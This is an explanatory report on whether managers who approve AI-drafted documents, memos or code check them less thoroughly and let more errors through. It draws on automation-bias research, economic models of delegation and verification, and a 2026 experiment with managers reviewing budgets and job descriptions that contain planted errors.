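# When managers approve AI work without checking it: does reduced verification let errors through?

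## What the question asks and how to measure an answer

When a company has an AI system write its documents, analyses or code, a person usually still approves the result before the company acts on it. That person is often a manager with little time to redo the work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from 2025 that put the share of organizations using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) between 23% and 35%. The question is whether managers who rely on AI work check it less, and whether less checking lets more errors into their decisions.

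Wiles and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case that has all the parts of this question. A mid-sized firm puts an AI system in charge of its accounts payable. When an invoice arrives, the system reads the vendor, amount and due date and matches the invoice to a purchase order. It then drafts a short memo that lists any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or a price that does not match, and recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the payment. The system can schedule the invoice for the next payment run by itself, but it cannot release the money until a manager signs.

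In this report, the AI system is the producer and the manager is the reviewer. Suppose a vendor bills $48,000 for an order agreed at $40,000, and the producer's memo wrongly states that the prices match. A reviewer who opens the purchase order will probably see the difference and hold the payment, while one who only reads the memo, finds it tidy and signs will miss it. If the first reviewer then opens the next order, finds nothing wrong and signs, the payment system will hold two identical signatures. Both are formal approvals, meaning recorded acts of signing off, but only the first reviewer's followed a real review, an examination thorough enough that it could have changed the verdict. (Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision.) A reviewer who is unsure can also escalate, which means asking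 someone else to review the work before it is final.

A company can have a manager's signature on every report and still not know how much the managers reviewed. Auditors faced this problem well before people worried about AI, because a company's internal controls often include a manager's review of a report, and the auditor has to judge whether that control works. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents auditors of US public companies, warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. It says auditors should look for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences. A staff alert from the PCAOB (2013), the board that oversees those auditors, includes the testing of management reviews among the areas where its inspectors had frequently cited significant deficiencies.

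### Three links

The worry about managers signing off on AI work rests on three linked claims: relying on the producer's work makes reviewers check less, checking less makes them find fewer errors, and the errors they miss change decisions.

Any of the three claims can be false even if the others are true. Reliance means using the producer's work as the basis for a decision, so a manager can base every payment on the memo and still open every purchase order. Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, define misuse as overreliance that can result in failures of monitoring or in biased decisions. That definition leaves open how often overreliance has these results. Less checking doesn't always mean fewer errors caught, either. If the manager stops re-adding columns that the software always adds correctly, detection stays the same. Many errors are also harmless.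 A finding that managers spend fewer minutes on AI drafts would therefore support only the first claim.

### Counting the errors that get through

Some arithmetic helps to keep the links apart. Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *q* the chance that a check happens, and *r* the detection rate when it does. Of the flawed outputs, the reviewer catches a share *qr*, so a share 1 − *qr* escapes. As a share of all outputs:

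undetected errors = *e*(1 − *qr*)

This accounting identity holds by definition if each flawed output contains one error and the reviewer corrects every error she finds. It doesn't predict how anyone behaves, but anyone who uses it to claim "more errors" must specify which quantity changed. The example below uses invented numbers for a manager who finds 40% of the errors when she checks.

| Arrangement | *e* | *q* | Share of errors that escape | Outputs with an undetected error |
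|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager checks every memo | 10% | 1 | 60% | 6% |
| Manager checks half the memos | 10% | 0.5 | 80% | 8% |
| Better producer, no checking | 4% | 0 | 100% | 4% |
| Better producer, manager checks every memo | 4% | 1 | 60% | 2.4% |

If the original producer writes a hundred memos and ten contain an error, a manager who checks them all might catch four and let six through. If she checks only half, she catches two and lets eight through, which is the outcome people fear. If a new producer errs only 4% of the time and she stops checking altogether, every error escapes, but only four flawed memos go through, two fewer than when she checked all of the original producer's work.

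Whether that is a success depends on the comparison. Undetected errors fell from 6% under the old arrangement to 4%, but that is still higher than the 2.4% for the same producer with the checks in place. So errors did not go up after the firm adopted AI, even though reduced checking let more of them through.

Dropping review does less harm when the review caught few errors. If 10% of the old memos contained an error before review, a manager who caught 40% of those errors let 6% of memos through with an error, so any unchecked producer with an error rate below 6% does better. If she caught 90%, only 1% of memos went through with an error, and an unchecked producer would need a rate below that to improve on her.

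Three complications arise in estimating these variables from real data. One is volume, because the number of flawed memos a firm passes can rise even as the rate falls. A firm that handles 1,000 memos at a 6% rate passes 60 flawed ones. If AI makes memos so easy to produce that the firm handles 2,000 at 4%, it passes 80.

Checking can also get shallower without getting rarer. If the manager still opens every memo but skims, so that *r* drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the result is the same 8% as when she checked half of them properly, but a log of opened files would show no change.

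The last is that a sensible reviewer does not check at random. Suppose she checks half the memos but picks those that look suspect, so her half includes eight of the ten flawed ones. She catches 3.2 on average and lets 6.8 through, which is closer to the 6 she would miss by checking everything than to the 8 she would miss by checking half at random. Strictly, then, *q* has to be the probability that a flawed output gets checked, and a measured fall in total checking can overstate the damage.

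The identity measures how often errors survive, but an undetected error harms a decision only if catching it would have changed the decision. The manager would have paid even if she had known that the memo misspelled the vendor's street, but she would have held the payment if she had known about an $8,000 overcharge. Multiplying the identity by the chance that a surviving error would have changed the decision can reverse the ranking of arrangements. If one in five of the errors in the 8% case matters, 1.6% of payments go wrong, compared with 2% if half of the errors in the 4% case matter. A producer that makes fewer but more consequential mistakes could therefore leave the firm worse off, which a count of errors would not show. Size matters as well, since one wrong decimal point on a large invoice can cost more than a year of small slips.

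### Precision, recall and F1

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters usually plant them. They then score the reviewer's flags for recall and precision. Recall (*r* above) is the share of the errors present that the reviewer found. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors.

Say a budget document contains ten errors. A reviewer flags five passages, and three of the flags are right. Her precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and her recall is 3/10, or 0.3. Researchers often combine the two into a single score called F1, their harmonic mean:

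F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, while the ordinary average would be 0.45. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a reviewer can't score well by gaming just one of them. Someone who flagged all hundred lines of the document would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.1. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but their F1 would be about 0.18.

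For undetected errors, though, recall is the number to look for first, and F1 is a slightly awkward measure. A second reviewer who flags ten passages and gets four right has precision 0.4, recall 0.4 and an F1 of 0.4. That is the same F1 as the first reviewer's, but he lets six errors through, one fewer than she does. F1 can also fall because a reviewer raises more false alarms, even if the same errors get through. False alarms do some harm, because the firm holds payments it should have made and people waste time, but *e*(1 − *qr*) doesn't include that harm.

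Wiles and colleagues' main measure is F1, calculated from counts pooled across all the documents a manager reviewed. Pooling gives more weight to documents with many errors. If a manager finds both errors in one document and two of eight in another, her pooled recall is 0.4, while the average of the two documents' recall rates is 0.625.

Recall is also measured per error, whereas a manager signs whole documents. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents found about 41% of the errors on average. If a document contains three errors and a reviewer has an independent 40% chance of finding each, about 94% of the time she signs a document that still contains at least one error. The simple identity doesn't account for this because it assumes one error per output.

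### History: cockpits and control rooms

Two terms now used in discussing oversight of AI come from older psychological research on people who supervise machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Complacency means poor monitoring of a system that the operator believes is working. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, is the classic statement of the underlying problem. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave operators whatever could not be automated, including monitoring the automation. Her central irony was that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial, even as the operator becomes worse at it because skills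 decay without use. Laboratory work on vigilance had also found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system well if it has run acceptably for a long time.

Some of Bainbridge's remarks apply almost directly to sign-off. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". She also called the monitor's task impossible when a firm uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, since the human then has no basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Her argument rested partly on speed, because an operator cannot check a fast computer in real time. That part applies less well to office work, where a manager who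 wants to compare a memo with the purchase order can do so. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge, objects to the field's habit of treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control, and argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without it. An example of useful variability is a manager who happens to remember that a certain vendor overbilled last spring.

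Experimental evidence followed a decade later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh put 40 people through four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low; for others it switched every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, likewise ties complacency to situations where manual tasks compete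 with the automated one for attention. Managers usually have other work besides reviewing, so part of what looks like misplaced trust may come from those competing demands.

### What different kinds of evidence could establish

Studies in simulated cockpits can only suggest what happens when a manager reviews a budget or code produced by an AI, but there are several kinds of more direct evidence. An economic model can show that checking may fall without any psychological bias. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, for example, some fully rational workers delegate too much and cut their oversight even as the baseline success rate improves. Such a model cannot show how often real managers do this. An experiment that gives managers documents with planted errors can measure how many they catch and, by varying one thing at random, identify what changes that rate. Experiments on other kinds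 of reviewers can vary the quality of the AI and measure how effort responds, but we have to guess whether managers would respond the same way. Records of real review work, such as the logs of software teams, can show whether habits shift over months under ordinary pressure, although they contain only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. Surveys can establish what managers believe they do. A documented failure can prove that all three links held at least once, but it cannot provide a rate because nobody counts the careless approvals that turned out fine. Trials of ways to increase checking can test the middle link by measuring whether detection also rises.

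## What economic models predict about relying and checking

Managers approved work they hadn't examined long before AI, and Aghion and Tirole (1997) give a well-known economic account of why. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* explains the gap between formal authority and real control by who has the information. If only the division head knows which of ten projects is any good, he largely controls the choice, even though only the chief executive can approve it.

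### Why a superior approves what she has not examined

In their model, a subordinate looks for a project worth doing and his superior decides whether to go ahead. Each can put effort into learning the projects' payoffs, and each learns either all of them or none. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she learns nothing, she can't tell the projects apart, and she won't pick one herself because at least one would be a disaster. She approves the subordinate's proposal instead, since it benefits her on average as long as their interests overlap.

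Let *B* be the value to her of the best project, *x* the chance that she learns the payoffs, and *y* the chance that the subordinate does. Let *k* be the share of *B* that his favourite project is worth to her on average, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. Her expected payoff is then

*xB* + (1 − *x*)*ykB* − the cost of her effort

Being informed gains the manager (1 − *yk*)*B*, because signing without checking already yields *ykB*. Suppose the best project is worth 100. If the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and his proposals are worth 90% of the best project, signing without checking yields 81, and complete knowledge would add only 19. If he is informed half the time, signing without checking yields 45 and complete knowledge would add 55. So she supervises less when the subordinate is better informed and when his interests are closer to hers, even if she is neither lazy nor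 too trusting.

It can also be efficient. The most obvious reason is that her time has other uses, and 19 may not cover the cost of a thorough investigation. Aghion and Tirole add a less obvious one. The subordinate's reward for finding a good project is some private benefit, such as experience, an easier job or a chance to show his ability, and he loses much of it whenever his boss overrules him. The more often she interferes, the less reason he has to look. A firm may therefore do better if its managers are too busy to interfere. In the model, the best firm always gives the superior more subordinates than would pay if their behaviour stayed the same, because her overload convinces them that their initiative will count. (She could promise to play golf instead, but they wouldn't believe her.)

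When a manager checks less, she approves some bad projects she would have stopped if she had looked. Urgency also leads her to check less. When a product will soon be obsolete, every week of investigation shortens the time it can be sold, so she investigates only briefly. If congruence (how closely the proposer's interests match hers) is high enough, she approves the project without investigating.

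### When the subordinate is an AI system

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so any application to AI is an inference from their equations. Their argument about initiative changes most clearly, because an AI accounts-payable system can't be promoted and won't put less work into the next invoice because a manager overruled it on the last one. The firm therefore has only one of its two reasons left for not checking the work, which is to save the manager's time. An overworked manager also gives up control without getting the initiative that human subordinates would show in return.

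A second change concerns the subordinate who knows nothing. In the model, he admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a random project might hurt him as well as the firm. The superior can therefore infer from any proposal that the subordinate has looked into it, which makes approving without checking much safer than it sounds. An AI system has no such stake. Unless its developers have built it to stop when information is missing, it may write a tidy memo whether or not it found the right purchase order. If the system is informed 90% of the time and writes a memo every time, one memo in ten is a guess, and the manager can't tell which.

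Much of the gap between a human subordinate's proposals and his boss's interest comes from his career, since he may favour the project that looks good on his CV. An AI producer has no career to advance. This raises the congruence between its proposals and the boss's interest, which in the model reduces the value of supervision. But congruence does not prevent honest mistakes, such as the invoice memo that wrongly reports matching prices.

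A footnote in the paper suggests a response that takes less work than a full investigation. A superior who can't evaluate the projects can still refuse to sign until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one. This works only if the evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it immediately. For the invoice, the manager could require the purchase order alongside the memo and compare the two numbers without searching for the file. A longer explanation from the AI wouldn't count, because the manager would have to take that on trust too.

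### Delegating and checking as a single choice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior is either fully informed or ignorant, but a real manager can glance at a memo, spot-check it or redo it. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats checking as a matter of degree. The person in the model can also do the task by hand, so the model covers both whether to use the AI and how much to check its work.

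The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is *d*, the probability that she hands the task to the AI, and the other is *s*, the effort she puts into checking what comes back. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. Let *w* be her success rate when she works by hand and *m* the AI's success rate. The probability that the task ends well is

*p*(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*)*w* + *dm* + *d*(1 − *m*)φ(*s*)*w*

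The three terms are the three ways to succeed. She does the task by hand and gets it right; or she hands it over and the AI gets it right; or the AI gets it wrong, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds. The function φ(*s*) is the probability that she notices an AI error if she puts in effort *s*. It starts at zero, because nobody finds errors without looking, and it rises with diminishing returns, because the first few minutes catch the obvious mistakes. In the paper's main example it is

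φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*)

where α is the worker's checking ability. At full effort, a worker with α = 0.5 finds half of the AI's errors, while one with α = 0.1 finds one in six.

Effort costs something too. Working by hand costs *c*, checking costs *v*(*s*), and the AI's own running cost is close enough to zero to ignore. The expected cost is

cost(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*)*c* + *d*[*v*(*s*) + (1 − *m*)φ(*s*)*c*]

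The last term is included because she has to do the task herself whenever she finds an error. In the main example, *v*(*s*) is *s*, and *c* is 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency at doing the job by hand. She gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, a difference of 14, and she picks the *d* and *s* that leave her best off after costs.

Her best choice is always one of three: working by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating and checking. With the paper's default values, she succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Delegating without checking therefore lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss worth 1.4 to her, so she prefers it to working by hand if being spared the work is worth more than 1.4. If she delegates, she also checks when the benefit of the first bit of checking outweighs the effort. People who are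 good at checking delegate and check. Those who are poor at it delegate without checking if they are slow at the task, and do the task themselves if they are quick.

The abrupt switches occur because, for any given checking effort, both the success probability and the cost change linearly with *d*. If delegating 10% of tasks makes her slightly better off, delegating all of them gives her ten times the gain, so she delegates everything. A tiny change in the AI or in her own skill can turn a gain from delegating into a loss, or the reverse, and so switch her between delegating everything and delegating nothing. In the main example, the switch between unchecked and checked delegation is more gradual, because her checking effort rises from zero without a jump.

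Training a worker to check slightly better can make her results slightly worse if it leads her to switch to delegating. For example, a worker who is quick by hand, with a cost of 1 per task, does everything herself at a checking ability of 0.35 and fails 25% of the time. At 0.36, she checks just well enough for delegation to be worthwhile, so she switches, and her failure rate rises to almost 26%. Further training would reverse this increase.

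### A worked example

The paper presents its results mostly as maps of regimes over α and β, so the numbers here come from solving its equations at a few points. With the default values and efficiency β at 0.5, working by hand or redoing a task costs the worker 2.5. Catching an AI error is worth 8 to her, because her second attempt gains 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 on average and costs 2.5. With the paper's detection function, she starts checking only if 16α(1 − *m*) exceeds 1.

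Suppose a weak checker, with α = 0.1, uses an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. The expression comes to 0.56, so he doesn't check. Doing the work by hand would cost him 2.5 and raise his expected results by only 1.4, so he delegates everything. His failure rate is 35%, compared with 25% if he had done the work himself. Delegating leaves him better off by 1.1 per task but makes the firm worse off.

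He would have delegated the work even to a worse AI. If the AI succeeds 57% of the time, he prefers to work by hand, and 25% of tasks fail. At 58%, he delegates without checking, and 42% fail. Further improvements in the AI reduce failures, but the failure rate doesn't return to 25% until the AI is as good as he is. This worker fits the popular fear about AI sign-off rather well, but the problem in his case was the decision to delegate. Even if he checked with full effort, he would miss five in six errors and about 31% of his tasks would fail, so requiring him to check would still leave the firm worse off than before it had the AI.

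Now take a better checker, α = 0.5, and let the AI improve.

| AI success rate | Checking effort *s* | Share of AI errors that escape | Undetected errors per 100 tasks | All failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.67 | 60% | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 79% | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last column is larger in the first two rows because she catches some errors and then fails when she redoes the task. As the AI gets better, she checks less and a larger share of its errors escapes, but fewer errors get through in total because the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the escaping share rises. She stops checking entirely once the AI is right 87.5% of the time.

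Still, her reduced checking cancels part of the improvement. If she had checked as much as in the first row, 12 errors per 100 tasks would have gone undetected with the 80% AI and 6 with the 90% AI. Because she checks less, about four more per 100 go undetected in each case. As long as she does some checking, the number of undetected errors is proportional to the square root of the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate reduces undetected errors by only about 29%.

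### Why the firm wants more checking than the worker does

If the worker and the firm had the same stakes, the AI would not leave the firm worse off. It adds options without removing any, and a worker who chose the best option for herself would also choose the best one for the firm. She might check less than before and let through errors she could have caught, but the time saved would outweigh the harm from those errors. A fall in checking therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

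In practice, the worker usually bears the effort and the firm bears most of the loss. A manager who misses an $8,000 overcharge may have an awkward conversation, but the company loses $8,000. Under the paper's default values, the firm has 26 at stake on each task and the worker has 14, and the firm bears 30% of her effort cost. The firm would therefore want the better checker to work at full effort in every row of the table, which would leave 17.5, 10 and 5 undetected errors per 100 tasks. The gap in effort is largest in the last row, where the AI is the best of the three. There she does no checking and the firm would like her to do as much as she can, though both are acting rationally.

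A firm that can observe checking can pay for it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* considers a bonus of 0.2 per unit of effort, which offsets a fifth of the worker's burden of checking. With the 65% AI, the bonus reduces the better checker's undetected errors from 20.9 to 18.7 per 100, and the firm gains even after paying her. With the 90% AI, the bonus is slightly too small to make her start checking. It doesn't make the weak checker start either. He would need more than 0.44, and he would then find very few errors. Training him to check better makes more sense than a bonus, and the paper's comparison of training options favours improving workers' checking ability over their speed in most cases.

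The reward also depends on the firm being able to see real effort, and in the model the worker can't fake *s*. That may not hold for sign-off work. If the firm measures effort by how long a file was open, a manager could collect the bonus while reading her email.

The paper varies many of its other assumptions. In these variants, workers can delegate part of a task, face easy and hard cases, correct an error without starting again, or have limited time. The three regimes still appear, though the boundaries between them are sometimes less sharp. The time limit matters most for managers, because it can make manual work or thorough checking impossible and lead people to delegate when they otherwise wouldn't. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior is in much the same position. The variants show that the logic is robust, but they all use values that the researchers picked to make the effects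 visible, so they don't show how common the bad regimes are.

### One clinician's X-rays

The paper connects the model to real data once, using an experiment in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers took one clinician and kept 38 cases of similar length. They counted a reading as a success only if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 17 of the 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15.

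From these figures they calculated that the clinician detected 9% of the AI's errors. That rate depends on a single X-ray, the difference between 14 successes and 15. The researchers also left out cases in which the clinician rejected a correct AI reading, because the model doesn't include that mistake. Such cases were only 4.9% of the total, but in this small sample they matter as much as the effect the researchers were measuring.

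The time data also needed adjusting, because the clinician took longer with the AI than without it. The researchers attributed part of the extra time to the interface and subtracted it, which left an assisted cost about a third below the unassisted one. They then inferred how much the clinician must care about success by assuming that the observed checking effort was already optimal, so the exercise can't test whether people check optimally. The paper presents it as an illustration of how to get from records to parameters, and it's reasonable to read it only as that.

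### When a better AI makes joint decisions worse

In the table above, a better AI always meant fewer undetected errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a similar-looking model but reaches a different conclusion. A recruiter must decide whether to hire or reject a candidate, who is either good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the more precise the AI, the more the scores of good and bad candidates differ. The recruiter uses the score to calculate the probability that the candidate is good. She can then follow the AI without any effort, or spend a fixed amount of effort to find out for certain.

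Her payoff from a correct decision is 1. If checking a candidate reduces her payoff by 0.2, she checks whenever the probability that the candidate is good is between 20% and 80%, and otherwise follows the score. A more precise AI moves these probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, so she checks fewer candidates.

She makes no mistakes when the AI is either useless or perfect. If it is useless, every candidate seems equally likely to be good or bad, so she examines them all. If it is perfect, she examines none of them. Anywhere in between, she sometimes trusts a wrong score. The table shows the results when half of the candidates are good and the effort cost is 0.2.

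| AI's accuracy by itself | Share of candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions, recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 89% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 45% | 4.4% |
| 97% | 5% | 1.2% |

When the AI improves from 65% to 80%, the error rate of the recruiter and the AI together nearly triples. They still do far better than the AI would alone, and the recruiter is happier because the effort she saves matters more to her than the accuracy she loses. Whether the firm should mind again depends on whether it cares more about accuracy than she does.

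The same improvement, from 65% to 80%, reduced undetected errors in the earlier example. The results differ because Dell'Acqua assumes that effort settles a case completely, so when the recruiter stops examining a candidate, the chance of error rises from zero to as much as 20%. In the earlier example, effort catches only some errors, and each additional minute catches fewer. When the AI improves, the worker first cuts the least productive minutes of checking, and the AI's lower error rate more than makes up for the errors those minutes would have caught.

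A variant of the delegation model uses a detection function in which the first bit of effort finds almost nothing, φ(*s*) = 1 − e^(−α*s*²). Real checking is often like that, since a manager who opens a file but closes it before finding the price has wasted her time. In this variant, the worker either checks thoroughly or doesn't check at all. With α = 1 and the other values as before, she checks at full effort when the AI is right 80% of the time, and about 7 errors per 100 tasks get through. At 81% she stops checking, and 19 get through. The AI would have to be right almost 93% of the time for unchecked work to have as few errors as the checked work did at 80%.

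A better AI can do harm even if effort doesn't guarantee accuracy, as long as the reviewer gives up a large, productive block of checking all at once. Dell'Acqua notes that joint performance would still dip in that case, but a perfect AI would end up ahead of the unaided human. He also tested the prediction on professional recruiters. For a manager, the practical issue is whether she can trim a check or must either do it or skip it. She can trim the proofreading of a memo but mostly can't trim reconciling it with the ledger, so I would expect the more worrying result with reconciliation.

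In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who examines a candidate always judges correctly. If she underrates the AI, she examines more candidates, so her distrust can only improve the decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this leaves out the case in which a person overrules a machine that is better than she is.

### Learning from work that nobody checked

In the models so far, the reviewer knows how good the AI is, except in the one case of distrust. A manager with a new system has to find this out, and how much she learns depends on how much she checks.

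If the better checker in the worked example believes the AI is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 65%, her belief is above the level at which she stops checking, so all 35 errors per 100 tasks get through. She finds none of them because she isn't looking, and this seems to confirm her belief. A small misjudgement would do little harm. If she believed the AI was right 70% of the time, about 23 errors per 100 tasks would get through, compared with 21 if she knew the true figure.

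The opposite mistake, trusting the AI too little, is easier to correct. If she believes the AI is right 65% of the time when it is right 90% of the time, she keeps checking. In 50 tasks she expects to catch about seven errors but catches two. After a few months she will probably trust the AI more and check less, as she should. Too much trust can therefore last much longer than too little, unless the errors are discovered some other way, such as through a vendor's complaint or an audit.

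Distrust can also last if the reviewer acts on it in a way that hides the outcome. de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study a person who supervises a machine over a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy shows whether disease is present, so a doctor who overrules the machine and skips the biopsy may never learn which of them was right. According to a summary from their school, ESMT Berlin (2023), the setting can keep people from learning whether the machine decides better, so someone who regularly overrides it doesn't necessarily dislike algorithms. A manager who rejects a project that the AI recommended is in the same position, because nobody will see how the project would have turned out.

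Their decision maker concentrates on getting the current case right because so much depends on it. The workers in the other models do the same, and value a check only for the error it might catch in the current task. But the reviewer also learns about the producer from a check, which is useful for every later task. A manager who took this into account would sometimes check a memo she was fairly sure was fine, especially in the first weeks with a new system or after an update. The amount of extra checking this justifies depends on how long she will use the system and how quickly it changes, and none of these models quantifies it.

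## An experiment with managers signing off on flawed documents

The models discussed so far use numbers that researchers chose, including the share of errors a reviewer finds. Wiles and colleagues measured that share in January 2026 by having several hundred managers review documents with planted errors. They varied what they told managers about who had written the drafts.

The figures here come from their draft of 13 March 2026, which they labelled preliminary. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a later version appeared in July under a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The main figures in that article match the March draft. (The draft dates the study to January 2025, which looks like a slip, since Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the trial on 6 January 2026.)

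### The task

Wiles and colleagues recruited private-sector managers in human resources and finance through a firm that supplies experts for research. All had at least two years of professional experience and reviewed the relevant kind of document at least once a quarter. About two-thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives. In a first survey, 1,261 people described how their companies used AI and checked a short document, which measured their ability beforehand. About a week later, 857 of them did the main task. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

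Each manager received five documents (job descriptions for HR managers, budgets for finance managers) and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Finishing all five meant spending an average of four minutes on each. Managers could highlight passages, flag errors and write comments.

The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three stories about where the drafts came from. Finance managers in the first group read that they had recently started using an AI tool and had used it to draft this year's budget reports. Those in the second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, their "AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart. The third group read nearly the same story about Alex, a human. Everyone reviewed the same documents with the same errors, so *e* in the earlier identity stayed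 fixed and only the share of errors that managers found could change.

The stories about the tool and ALEX-3 differ in more than the label. ALEX-3 has been on the team for six months, so a manager might reasonably assume that it does decent work, whereas she has only just started using the tool. This could explain part of any difference in results between the two. Comparing ALEX-3 with the human Alex avoids the problem, because Alex has also been on the team for six months.

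Some participants also didn't take in what they had been told about who drafted the documents. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89% of the ALEX-3 group.

### Most of the errors got through under every label

On average, the label made almost no difference. Managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's work found 41% of the errors. The estimates for ALEX-3's work and Alex's work were both 0.3 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 2 points for ALEX-3. Wiles and colleagues report no statistically significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. Given that standard error, the data are compatible with the AI-employee label lowering the average by up to about 4 points, but very hard to reconcile with a drop of 10 points.

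The managers were experienced and familiar with this kind of review, but they caught only 41% of the planted errors, whatever the researchers told them about the author. About 30% of the passages they flagged contained no planted error. The time limit probably explains some of this, and managers with more time would presumably find more errors. But many managers don't have more time, and four minutes doesn't seem absurdly short for a busy manager to spend on a budget document.

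The scoring may even slightly overstate how well the managers did. The detection figures leave out 100 of the 813 managers, who never submitted their reviewed documents. Wiles and colleagues also treat the F1 score as missing for anyone who flagged nothing, which would include a manager who opened the files and approved them all, the clearest case of sign-off without review. The share of managers who submitted nothing was similar under all three labels, so these gaps don't explain how the labels compare.

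### Managers whose firms list AI agents on the org chart

In the first survey, 23% of managers said their company listed AI agents on its organizational or work charts. The effects that made the study well known appear only among these managers. Wiles and colleagues had expected a pattern like this. The term "AI employee" describes something real at a company that has given its agents job titles, but it may sound like marketing at one that has never treated software as staff.

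| Outcome | Tool label, org-chart firms | Effect of AI-employee label, org-chart firms | Effect of AI-employee label, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Asked for a second review, with a reward or penalty attached | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Responsibility the manager assigned to herself | 51% | −9 points | +1 point |
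| Responsibility she assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

F1 fell 7 points from 44, which gives the 16% drop that Wiles and colleagues report. Recall fell 7 points from 37, or about 19%. The relative change is smaller when measured in missed errors. Out of 100 planted errors, these managers would miss 63 under the tool label and 70 under the AI-employee label, an increase of about 11%. The AI-employee label made checking worse, but managers who thought they were checking a tool would also have missed most of the errors that the ALEX-3 group missed.

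The experiment shows that a label changed how well some managers detected errors, and reduced checking is the most natural explanation. If these managers had only become more reluctant to flag doubtful passages, they would have missed more errors, but their remaining flags should have been right more often. Instead, precision seems to have fallen along with recall, although the estimate for precision is less certain. That pattern fits poorer checking better than greater reluctance to flag, but it is only indirect evidence about effort. Everyone had the same 20 minutes, and Wiles and colleagues report neither the time managers spent on the documents nor the number they finished.

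Asking the managers about their habits would not have revealed the problem. In the first survey, 66% of managers at org-chart firms said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

The experiment also cannot show how many of the extra missed errors would have changed what a firm did. No company adopted any of the budgets or hired from any of the job descriptions, and every planted error counted equally in the scoring.

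### How far to trust the subgroup result

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned managers to read about either ALEX-3 or a tool, so comparing those two groups within the org-chart firms is fair. The claim that the org chart makes managers sensitive to the label has much weaker support, because the researchers couldn't randomize where people worked and the two kinds of firm differ in other ways. Of the managers at org-chart firms, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the rest. They were also more junior, and 43% were managers below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere.

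The researchers checked whether heavy AI use, working in technology or working at a large firm produced the same pattern, and none did. They didn't report the same check for seniority. That seems a pity, because a middle manager has more people above her than a senior one who might catch what she misses, and she may be more used to passing work upwards.

The subgroup is also small. If it made up the same 23% of the 813, it had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 per label, and fewer still submitted their documents. For F1, a 95% interval for the difference in the label's effect between org-chart firms and other firms runs from about 1 to 16 points. Bedard's registration lists a planned sample of about 260 people per label and includes error detection and escalation among the primary outcomes. Its public part doesn't mention org charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders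 can't confirm that the researchers chose this split in advance. The researchers asked about org charts before assigning the labels, so the labels can't have influenced the answers.

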